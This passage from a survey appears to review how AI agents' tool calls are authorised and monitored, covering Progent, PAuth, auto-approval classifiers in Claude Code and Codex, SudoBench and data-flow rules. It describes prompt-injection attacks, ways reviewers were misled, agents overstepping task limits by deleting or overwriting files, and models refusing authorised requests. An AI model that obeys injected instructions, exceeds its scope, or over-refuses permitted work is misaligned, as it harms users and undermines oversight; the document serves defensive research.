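Of the three systems that derive a policy from the task or plan, only Progent was tested for how often attacks on working agents succeeded. Shi and colleagues used two benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB, with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o both running the agent and writing the policy. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rates were 70.3% without it and 3.9% with it. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent.

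In these runs, Progent approved every expansion of permissions automatically, to imitate a careless user. The attack rates were therefore low because the model seldom wrote a rule that the attacker needed, not because of the approval rule. Attacks designed to make the model add permissions raised the rate only slightly. This is encouraging, but the rate may not stay low, given the success of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's rewritten emails.

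Claude Sonnet 4 was already fairly resistant to attacks, and Progent reduced the attack success rate on agents running it from 6.8% to 0.5%. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules brought the rate on ASB to zero, because a person who knew which tools to trust could list them.

Shi and colleagues left two of AgentDojo's attacks out of their test of Progent. In these attacks, hostile text steers the agent towards one legitimate hotel instead of another. They consider the attacks outside Progent's scope because booking either hotel is consistent with the task. The exclusion is reasonable, but it also shows a general limit of argument checks. If the user asks for a good hotel and leaves the choice to the agent, the policy has to allow whichever hotel the agent picks.

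Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark of 100 tasks to test PAuth, 95 adapted from AgentDojo and five new ones about shopping. They replayed the correct calls for each task, then issued 634 altered calls that changed an amount or recipient, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition. PAuth blocked all 634. Like the zero that Hagverdiyev found for scoped tokens, this is what a correctly working check should produce, because every altered call was designed to depart from the task.

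Legitimate calls are a harder test, since a rule that is too strict would block them. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to include every necessary detail, PAuth authorised all 100 without asking the user anything. With the original wording, it authorised 71, and the other 29 led to a question for the user. In the security result, "blocked" also means that the service asks the user, who could still approve a harmful call. Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038, depending on the model, and each service involved pays this separately.

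Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, and tested whether MiniScope found smaller permissions than language models did, but they did not measure attacks. Proprietary models matched MiniScope's answer in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–6% to an agent's running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it prompted the simulated user to confirm 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious that user was.

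An analysis using MiniScope also found that six of the connectors linking ChatGPT and Claude to outside services requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes covering 50 operations when its tools needed 32. Those scopes allowed it to change and delete mail, although it only offered tools for reading mail.

Millstone and colleagues show most clearly how much useful work strict enforcement can prevent. Over 3,621 trials with four models, they compared agents that had their restrictions only in the prompt with agents whose calls also passed through the team's enforcement system. The agents worked on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two products for tracking work requests. The system cut the share of trials with a leak of protected data or a forbidden action from 57.6% to 0.2%, but it also cut the share of requests fulfilled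 from 79.1% to 60.9%.

The drop in fulfilled requests is partly due to tasks that agents had previously completed unsafely. The system raised the share of tasks completed without a leak or forbidden action by 21.8 percentage points. But it also removes protected data from what the tools return, so argument checks alone don't explain either change.

### What agent frameworks check by default

Most developers build agents with a framework, a ready-made library that sends requests to the model and runs the tools it selects. In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of the public source code of two general frameworks, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. He asked whether anything checks the argument values in a model's tool call against a policy before the tool runs, and refuses the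 call if the check fails.

By default, LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex don't check whether a tool call and its arguments are authorised for the user's task. LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check that the arguments have the right form, and run it. LlamaIndex also confirms that the tool exists and passes the model's arguments to it. A bank account number in the right format passes these checks whether it belongs to the merchant the user meant to pay or to a thief. Developers can add human approval, but they have to set it up themselves.

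Stripe's toolkit adds a list of permitted actions, and developers can use an API key (a credential that identifies the developer's program) with restricted permissions. Both limit which operations the agent can perform. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on the amount, customer and currency the model chooses.

These findings concern defaults in public code. Mellafe Zuvic does not claim to have found a security flaw in any product, and he could not examine what Stripe's own servers check. Still, a developer might easily assume that a framework that lists the tools and requires a format for each argument also checks whether a call is authorised. That assumption is riskier with the cheaper models that developers might choose for high-volume work. In his companion tests, these models attempted an unauthorised action in 60.3% of attacks on average, compared with 18.9% for the leading models.

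ScopeGate adds the missing check. Before a tool runs, it asks:

- whether the operator's policy lists the tool;
- whether restricted arguments, such as a recipient's account, are on the approved list;
- whether a payment is a valid number within the allowed limit;
- whether the application has supplied an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request, for tools that need one.

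A call does not run if it fails any of these tests or causes an error during them. The idempotency key helps prevent duplicate payments like the one in Hagverdiyev's pilot, which happened despite a list of permitted actions and resources.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed call that changed a merchant's payout account to one the merchant had not approved. LangChain made the change in a simulated payment system. ScopeGate refused the same call because the account was not on its list. It also refused all 48 calls in a set designed to get past it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could see the reasons for earlier refusals. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten is too few to estimate how often it would block ordinary work.

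The tests also showed that a check on arguments can fail because of an error in its own code. An early version of ScopeGate rejected payments above the limit but let through an amount that was not a valid number. Mellafe Zuvic fixed this by requiring a real number within the permitted range.

### Authority as effects

Argument checks rely on a call doing what its name and arguments suggest. That may stop being true if a company changes its tool. A document summariser might start sending files to an outside analysis service without any change to its name or arguments, and an agent's existing policy would still allow the call.

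*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) proposes granting authority over effects instead of tools. An effect is a consequence, such as reading a file, disclosing a summary to Alice or spending $50. Before a task begins, the agent receives a grant that lists the effects it may cause. Each service supplies a signed effect contract, which describes everything a call could do, including what happens to data that the service passes on.

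Let C be the set of effects in the grant and κ(c) the set of effects that the contract gives for a call c. The system allows the call only if κ(c) ⊆ C. If the contract is accurate, every effect of an allowed call is in κ(c) and therefore in C. A hostile message can influence which calls the agent attempts, but it cannot produce an effect outside the grant if every call is checked.

In Wei and Xiong's example, the grant permits disclosing a summary to Alice, but a document that the agent reads contains an instruction to copy in Bob. The contract for a message to Bob includes disclosing the summary to him, which the grant does not permit, so the system refuses. If the user had allowed both Alice and Bob as recipients, the document could still influence which of them received the summary, because the user left that choice open.

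Effects also let a system compare ways of doing the same task. An agent might summarise receipts on the user's device or send them to an outside service. MiniScope would calculate the smallest set of permissions needed for whichever plan the agent submitted. Under Wei and Xiong's proposal, the agent first looks for a plan that fits the existing grant. If its plan uses the outside service, the user sees that this would disclose the receipts.

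The guarantee depends on accurate contracts, which may be hard to obtain. If another company runs the service, somebody might have to write the contract from the company's documentation and the service's observed behaviour. The check will miss any effect the contract omits. If the contract for a mail service can specify only that a call "sends mail", and not to whom, it has to include every possible recipient, so the system will refuse even the message to Alice.

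Wei and Xiong say that they have not measured the system in deployment. Their proofs establish what would follow if services supplied accurate contracts and every call went through the check. The proofs don't show that companies would write such contracts or that users would tolerate the refusals.

### When the recipient is in the mail

Authorising each task and each argument works best when the user can say at the start what the agent should do. Suppose the user instead tells the mail assistant, "Dana's message says who is handling the repair. Send that person the floor plan." The policy can let the assistant read Dana's message and send the floor plan, but the user hasn't said which address to allow. If the policy allows any recipient, an attacker can use a hostile instruction to choose one, and if it allows none, the assistant can't finish the task.

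The main objection to task-scoped authorisation is that a request may not contain the details needed to authorise it. People use agents partly to avoid working out those details themselves, and an agent often learns what it needs to do only by reading. PAuth's results suggest that the problem is common. Leaving aside the shopping tasks, which were complete by design, PAuth asked a question in 29 of the 95 AgentDojo tasks, so about three in ten lacked some necessary detail. But AgentDojo deliberately makes some tasks depend on files and web pages, to create openings for attacks, and ordinary requests may differ.

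Progent's results are more favourable. Its model wrote a policy before the agent read anything, and that policy, unchanged, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5% without making the agent less useful. For most of these tasks, the request seems to have contained enough information to write the policy. However, Shi and colleagues allowed all non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task, so the model never had to predict what the agent would need to read.

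Sometimes the policy can specify how to find a value without containing it. If the user asks the assistant to reply to Dana, the policy can require that the recipient be the sender of Dana's message, as the mail service recorded it. Sharma and colleagues use a rule of this kind for a user who wants to refund $10 to a friend. The task doesn't name the friend's account, but the bank can identify the incoming payment and permit a refund only to whoever made it. The method needs a record like the bank's, so it doesn't work for the repair, where the address appears only in the text Dana wrote and the mail service can't verify it.

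The assistant could ask for more authority at that point. Progent treats adding a recipient as an expansion of authority, so the user would see a request to send mail to a particular address. This is much more informative than MCP's step-up authorisation, where the user decides whether the assistant may send mail at all. Under PAuth, the assistant would instead read Dana's message first, rewrite the task with the address highlighted, and ask the user to sign the new version. The user would then see the whole task and make one decision before anything irreversible happens.

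Such requests may be fairly rare. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of Progent's policy updates added permissions. This is a share of updates, not tasks, so we can't infer from it how often a user would be interrupted. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. But Shi and colleagues assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would reject a malicious recipient. A user who has never met the person doing the repair might not recognise the wrong address.

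The alternative is to let only trusted sources add to the policy. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent, CapScope, that works this way. It predicts what the task will require and sets limits for the whole task from that prediction, before it has access to text from the code repository or any tool output. A hostile comment in the code therefore can't influence the limits.

A mail assistant could also treat the user's address book as a trusted source. In an example from Wei and Xiong, the user asks an agent to send a report to "my manager", and the grant lets the agent take the address from the company's staff directory but not from a receipt it reads along the way. For the repair, a similar rule would let the assistant take the name "Sam" from Dana's message but require it to find Sam's address in the user's contacts. A hostile message might still cause the assistant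 to send the floor plan to the wrong contact, but not to a stranger. If Sam was not in the contacts, the assistant would have to ask.

Some requests let outside content decide entirely what the agent does. In Shi and colleagues' running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account. Neither the user's request nor an address book could have supplied the permissions for this. A system that accepted only trusted sources would stop after reading the email, and one that allowed permissions to be expanded would have to ask the user. Even then, if someone had taken over Alice's account and written the email, the user would see a list of tasks from Alice, as expected, and would probably approve it.

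## The case for judging each action, by a person or by a model

Sometimes neither a token nor a policy written in advance can settle whether an agent may do something, as with the list of tasks in Alice's email. A person or a model then has to judge the action when the agent proposes it. One view is that the user should do this, because only the user knows what they meant. Someone who asks an agent to clear out old test files may know that a colleague still needs some of them, even if the request doesn't mention it. The opposing view is that a second model should compare each action with the user's request and interrupt the user only when something looks wrong, because people who have to approve dozens of actions a day stop reading them.

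Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write software by editing files and running commands on a developer's computer. They often have the same access to that computer as the developer, so judging each action may be the main limit on what they do.

### Prompts, standing rules and skipped approvals

An approval prompt asks the user to allow or refuse an action before it runs. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows one before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users who tire of the prompts can write a standing allow-rule, which lets every action of a certain kind run without a prompt, or switch to a mode that skips approval entirely.

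Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Anthropic infers that many people approve commands by reflex. That may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. A user might reject a plan because it is badly designed, and most commands are probably harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

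The figures on standing rules are more worrying. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Anthropic says that 5% allowed any command at all, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first, since a Python program can do almost anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off. OpenAI's paper *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside the company allowed every command beginning with the word "python".

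*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links these habits to damage in an analysis of 290 reports of agents harming users' files. It finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the agent ran with automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. The sample contains only cases of damage, so it cannot show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

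Developers have reasons for what they approve. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners considered an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where the agent was running. But how much attention they gave each action also depended on trust and time pressure. The researchers therefore advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may be tired.

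### How often people stop a dangerous action

Anthropic tested this directly with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved.

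Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Claude Code's classifier, a model that judges actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. Both missed the remaining 110.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue from repeated prompts could explain the drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others in other ways.

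Anthropic makes the product that did better in this comparison. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer working on a company's live database would probably read more carefully. But a refusal rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands is far too low for approval prompts to count as a reliable limit.

Independent research has found less extreme results. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked to approve or reject each action. For the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group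 first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| How decisions were made | Average number of prompts | Excessive actions blocked | Excessive actions approved when shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant judged every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model referred doubtful actions to participant | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
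| Participant set rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. An "ask" rule defers the decision to a later prompt, and participants usually approved when the prompt came. They approved 24 of 56 excessive actions of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take. The difference between the group that used rules and the group that used model review was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

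The model in the second group referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved almost half of them. Better detection helps little if the person making the final decision is inclined to agree. Still, some approvals may have been deliberate. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they had not requested but may well have found useful. The money and messages were also imaginary.

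Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who hadn't (43%). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may hear of more problems and see more prompts. The sample was not representative, and the developers reported their own behaviour.

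There is also some evidence of habituation in a different task, code review. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found that reviewers approved 30.1% of agents' proposed code changes early on and 36.8% later, while their approval rate for human-written changes fell.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes three routes that an action can take:

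- Actions that only read or search run immediately, as do those covered by a user's narrow allow-rules. Auto mode suspends broad rules like the one for Python.
- Edits to files inside the project run immediately too, because the developer can review and undo them later.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, where hostile instructions are most likely to appear. If a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a web address and the agent obeys, the classifier has enough reason to block the call without seeing the instruction, because the agent is sending passwords to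 an address that the user never mentioned.

If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent picks a job from a list, the classifier in this design cannot check whose job it is, because the list is not part of its input.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second processes the same information again but reasons before deciding. Anthropic's March tests show the benefits and drawbacks of the second stage.

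| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

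In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite part of the project's history. The request is related to the action but does not authorise it. The best argument for asking the user is that, if they were paying attention, they would know at once whether they had authorised the action.

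When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code escalates to the user. A separate scan checks tool results for injected instructions and warns the agent when it finds something suspicious.

Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who skipped approvals but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully checked every action. In August it claimed that auto mode matches or beats manual review. The August claim is about typical users, so the two statements are compatible.

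Some of the August evidence comes from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems. Also, a model graded the harm. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic used some of the results to improve it.

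Model review spread quickly during 2026. Auto mode began in March as a research preview, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. In August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans, and on 22 October Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow the next week. GitHub released a similar feature for its Copilot coding agent on 26 October. *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands* (Rojas, 2026) describes how a model approves clearly safe requests and leaves the rest to the user.

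The choice of mode also needs protection, because an attacker would benefit from turning approvals off. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), settings stored in a code project cannot switch a session to auto mode or to the mode that skips approvals.

### Auto-review at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but has no network access by default. It must ask for approval to do anything outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a feature of the same name that keeps these limits and changes only who answers the requests, replacing the user with a separate agent.

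Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720. Of the 7 it refused, Codex found another way to proceed in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

Auto-review thus approved about 99% of the actions it reviewed, compared with the 97% that Anthropic reports for people. A high approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. The important measure is how many of the approved actions are dangerous, which requires a separate test.

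In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions. It also refused 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI included other kinds of attack, such as deleting or tampering with data, the rate fell to 90.2%, though its researchers considered many of the additional misses too minor to matter. These results aren't comparable with Anthropic's because the companies used different test cases.

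The two designs also fail in different ways. Claude Code's classifier judges shell commands even if they affect only the project, but it may misjudge them. Codex's sandbox reliably contains whatever runs inside it, but Auto-review never checks those actions. It would therefore not stop Codex from deleting a file in a folder where Codex is allowed to work. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and they do not expect such systems to provide firm guarantees.

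### When nobody has stated the limit

A model can compare an action only with what the user said. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code (a coding agent from Alibaba) routine jobs such as restarting services and deleting old files, and each agent's own checker reviewed its actions. They deliberately left the limits of the jobs unclear. For example, the user might ask the agent to delete old files from a set of experiments without mentioning that it should delete only the user's own.

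When the agents tried to exceed these unstated limits, the checkers approved 54% of the actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. Of the 143 actions in question, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the checkers had little chance of enforcing it.

The researchers then added the missing limits to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again. They also repeated the original test, and the rates for Claude Code changed noticeably because its checker doesn't always give the same answer.

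| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With limits stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error. When the agents repeated all 128 jobs with the limits stated, they also attempted no out-of-scope actions.

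Using a more powerful model as the checker did not help in the same way. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions than before. Claude Code missed only 1 of 24, but this was because the new model refused to answer in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. So it also blocked many legitimate actions.

Even a stated limit did not always determine whether an action was approved. Codex's checker rates how well the request authorises an action and how risky the action is. In one run, it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because the harm seemed small or reversible.

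These results support the claim that users know something the model doesn't, but they don't show that users should approve every action. Stating the limit once, at the start, removed most of the errors, much as a policy fixed before the task would. The difficulty is getting users to state their limits. Yang and colleagues copied theirs from the benchmark's answer key, and real users might leave some out. They also did not test attackers who adapt to the checker.

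### Whether models respect stated authorisation

If the limits are clear, perhaps the agent's own model could apply them without a separate checker. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. Both scenarios in a pair contained the same request and document, but the agent had authority to act in only one. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to send a client's contact list to a colleague. The agent should send the list if a verified member of staff wrote the memo, and refuse if an unverified outsider did.

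Let e be 1 if the model acts when it has authority, and 0 otherwise. Let r be 1 if it refuses when it lacks authority, and 0 otherwise. The score for a pair is

J = e × r

A model that always acts has r = 0, and one that always refuses has e = 0, so both score zero.

The researchers first gave the models no information about authority, as in the four open-source agent systems they had examined. They then labelled each document with its author and whether the system had verified that author, and listed what the user was allowed to do.

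| Condition | Acted when authorised | Refused when not authorised | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authority information | 61.0% | 40% | 5.8% |
| Author labels and list of permissions | 62.9% | 86% | 49.3% |
| The same, with a perfect outside check | 62.9% | 100% | 62.9% |

With no information, the two halves of a pair looked the same to the model, so it could pass only through random variation in its answers. The labels and permissions made unauthorised actions much rarer but barely affected how often models did what they were allowed to do. In 22% of a sample of 500 failures on authorised requests, the model refused on the grounds that the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, even though the user had permission. In another 12%, it claimed that some authorisation was missing when it was not.

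The perfect outside check blocks every unauthorised action, so r is always 1 and the score equals e. But it cannot make a model carry out a legitimate action it has refused. Tighter enforcement therefore solves only part of the problem, and a model that refuses too many legitimate actions can make a well-designed permission system look more restrictive than it is.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Given both kinds of information, GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98% of unauthorised requests but completed only 33–61% of authorised ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests but refused only 32% of unauthorised ones. Siu and colleagues ran these tests in April and May 2026, and newer models may do better. The test's five-turn limit also caused some of the failures on authorised requests. Excluding those failures, the models completed 66.7% of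 authorised requests.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a related benchmark for agents in companies, suggests that many violations result from the order in which an agent works. Of 1,115 violations, 78.3% occurred because the agent read a protected source before checking whether it was allowed to. Only 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that already had enough evidence. A model may thus be able to apply a rule correctly and still break it by acting before looking it up. A service that checks permissions on every request does not have this problem.

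### The argument from a robust model

Restrictions can block useful work at any time, but they prevent harm from a prompt injection only if the model has already obeyed it. If models almost never obey injected instructions, people can reasonably give agents broader permissions and get more work done. The best evidence for this view is a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned from another company, Trajectory Labs.

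Anthropic reports that the test ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. Trajectory Labs had kept the scenarios, which contained hidden instructions, from Anthropic. Outside the test, a successful attack could have led to irreversible harm such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. The agents ran both with and without an approval layer.

| Model | Approval layer | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
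| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% for each |
| Anthropic's latest models, on average | None | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 19.03% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Claude itself stopped nearly all the attacks, leaving very few for auto mode to block. Claude with no approval layer also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol with one. On this evidence, the choice of model mattered more than the approval layer.

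There are several reasons for caution about the comparison between the companies. The attackers had optimised their attacks against an older Claude model. All the agents used a browser connection built for the test, which lacked the protections in either company's browser products. OpenAI had also updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

More importantly, a result of zero successful attacks doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. Even if all 720 attempts on a model were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.4%. Ten runs of one scenario are not independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the upper bound to about 4%. These bounds apply only to attacks like the ones tested. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave way to repeatedly rewritten attacks. Nobody has shown that the newer Claude models would do the same,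 but a test with fixed attacks can't rule it out.

An attack with a low success rate can still succeed many times if it reaches enough agents. At 0.09%, a message that 100,000 agents read would succeed about 90 times, and the agents' permissions would determine how much damage each success did. An agent that resists strangers' instructions can also make mistakes of its own. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, all the out-of-scope actions came from ordinary requests with no attacker involved.

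A robust model therefore weakens the case for restrictions that block a lot of useful work to prevent minor harm. Robustness is a much weaker reason to let an agent take irreversible actions that its task doesn't need.

### When the approved action is not the one that runs

A command may not do what the reviewer who approved it expected. Suppose an agent proposes a standard command to remove old build files and compile a program again. Each project has its own file defining what that command does, so it could delete only the build files in one project but also delete the source code in another. A person or model that reads only the command cannot tell which will happen.

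*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Caper that judges a command's effects instead. Caper saves a copy of the agent's workspace, then runs the command with the network disconnected. It gives a model a short report of what the command did, such as which files it changed and whether it read any passwords or tried to contact an outside address. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

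The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. They paired each task with a harmless version that had the same request and command. A model that read the whole conversation but not the report allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. With the report, these rates fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. Claude Code's auto mode allowed harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, and replacing its classifier with Caper reduced this to 6.9%. The researchers designed the tasks to hide harm from anyone who reads only the command, so these results are weak evidence of how often auto mode fails in ordinary work.

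An action can also change after someone has approved it. The makers of two coding tools, Cursor and AWS's Kiro, have disclosed and patched flaws that could leave an approval valid for something the user had not seen.

The remedy is to tie each approval to the exact operation. The system that shows the prompt should record the tool, the resource, every argument and the version of any file or setting that determines what the action does. Just before the action runs, the system should compare this record with the current values and ask for approval again if anything has changed. Caper does something similar by keeping the result that the model reviewed, so the command never runs a second time under different conditions.

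For the mail assistant, this would mean showing the user the recipient, the full text and any attachments, then sending exactly that message. A sender-constrained token would not be enough, because DPoP's signature does not cover the body of the request. The assistant also could not send the email first and reverse the action later, as Caper does, because nobody can recall an email once it has reached a stranger. If every small change to a draft requires a new approval, the user will see more prompts and may read each one less carefully.

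## The case for controlling where data may go

A reviewer who judges each action separately can miss harm that two actions cause together. Suppose the mail assistant opens a letter about its user's salary and later adds a note to a document that the whole office can read. The user has permission to do both, and neither action looks wrong by itself. But if the note includes the salary from the letter, the assistant has revealed it to the whole office.

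Advocates of controlling where data may go conclude that limits must cover combinations of permissions as well as single calls. The simplest approach is to forbid dangerous combinations. A more elaborate one is information-flow control, which labels data by origin and sensitivity and enforces rules on where it may go.

### Two rules about combinations

The best-known rule comes from Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent all three of the following:

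- access to the user's private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images could reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that an attacker could use to steal data.

When an agent can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send data out, a hostile message can lead it to fetch private data and send it to the attacker. Researchers have reported this in products from Microsoft, GitHub and GitLab. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents it.

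The rule severely limits a mail assistant. A mailbox combines private data with untrusted content, because anyone can write to it, so the assistant must give up external communication. Blocking outgoing mail is not enough, because, as Willison points out, an agent can also pass data to an attacker by loading an image from the web or showing the user a link to click.

The trifecta is about stolen data, but an agent can also delete files or pay a thief without revealing anything private. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such actions too. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

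- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state (alter something, such as a file or a booking) or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context, Meta requires supervision through human approval or some other reliable check. Meta gives the example of an email assistant, which could follow the rule in three ways.

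| Property given up | How the assistant works | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with mail from anyone new |
| Private data and sensitive systems | It runs in a test environment | Help with the real mailbox |
| Free communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Unattended replies to strangers |

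An agent can sometimes change which two properties it has partway through a task. For example, it could browse the web and then open internal files, provided it can no longer communicate externally.

Willison welcomed the addition of "changing state" in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), but later added that untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm without any private data. For example, a hostile comment could lead an agent that maintains a public website to deface it, even if the agent holds no secrets. The exception for supervised agents also depends on how well people supervise them, and in Anthropic's test people refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

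A developer can easily apply both rules by checking them against a list of the agent's tools. But the rules restrict what an agent can do, regardless of what it actually does. An assistant with all three properties breaks the Rule of Two even if it only ever sends meeting times.

### How labels work

Information-flow control permits more by tracking the data itself. Wei and Xiong trace it to 1970s security models and the idea that data carries its restrictions with it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for agents.

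Each piece of data gets a label when a tool first reads it. The label can be a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the data and t is either "trusted" or "untrusted". When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter half of each label:

(R₁, t₁) combined with (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

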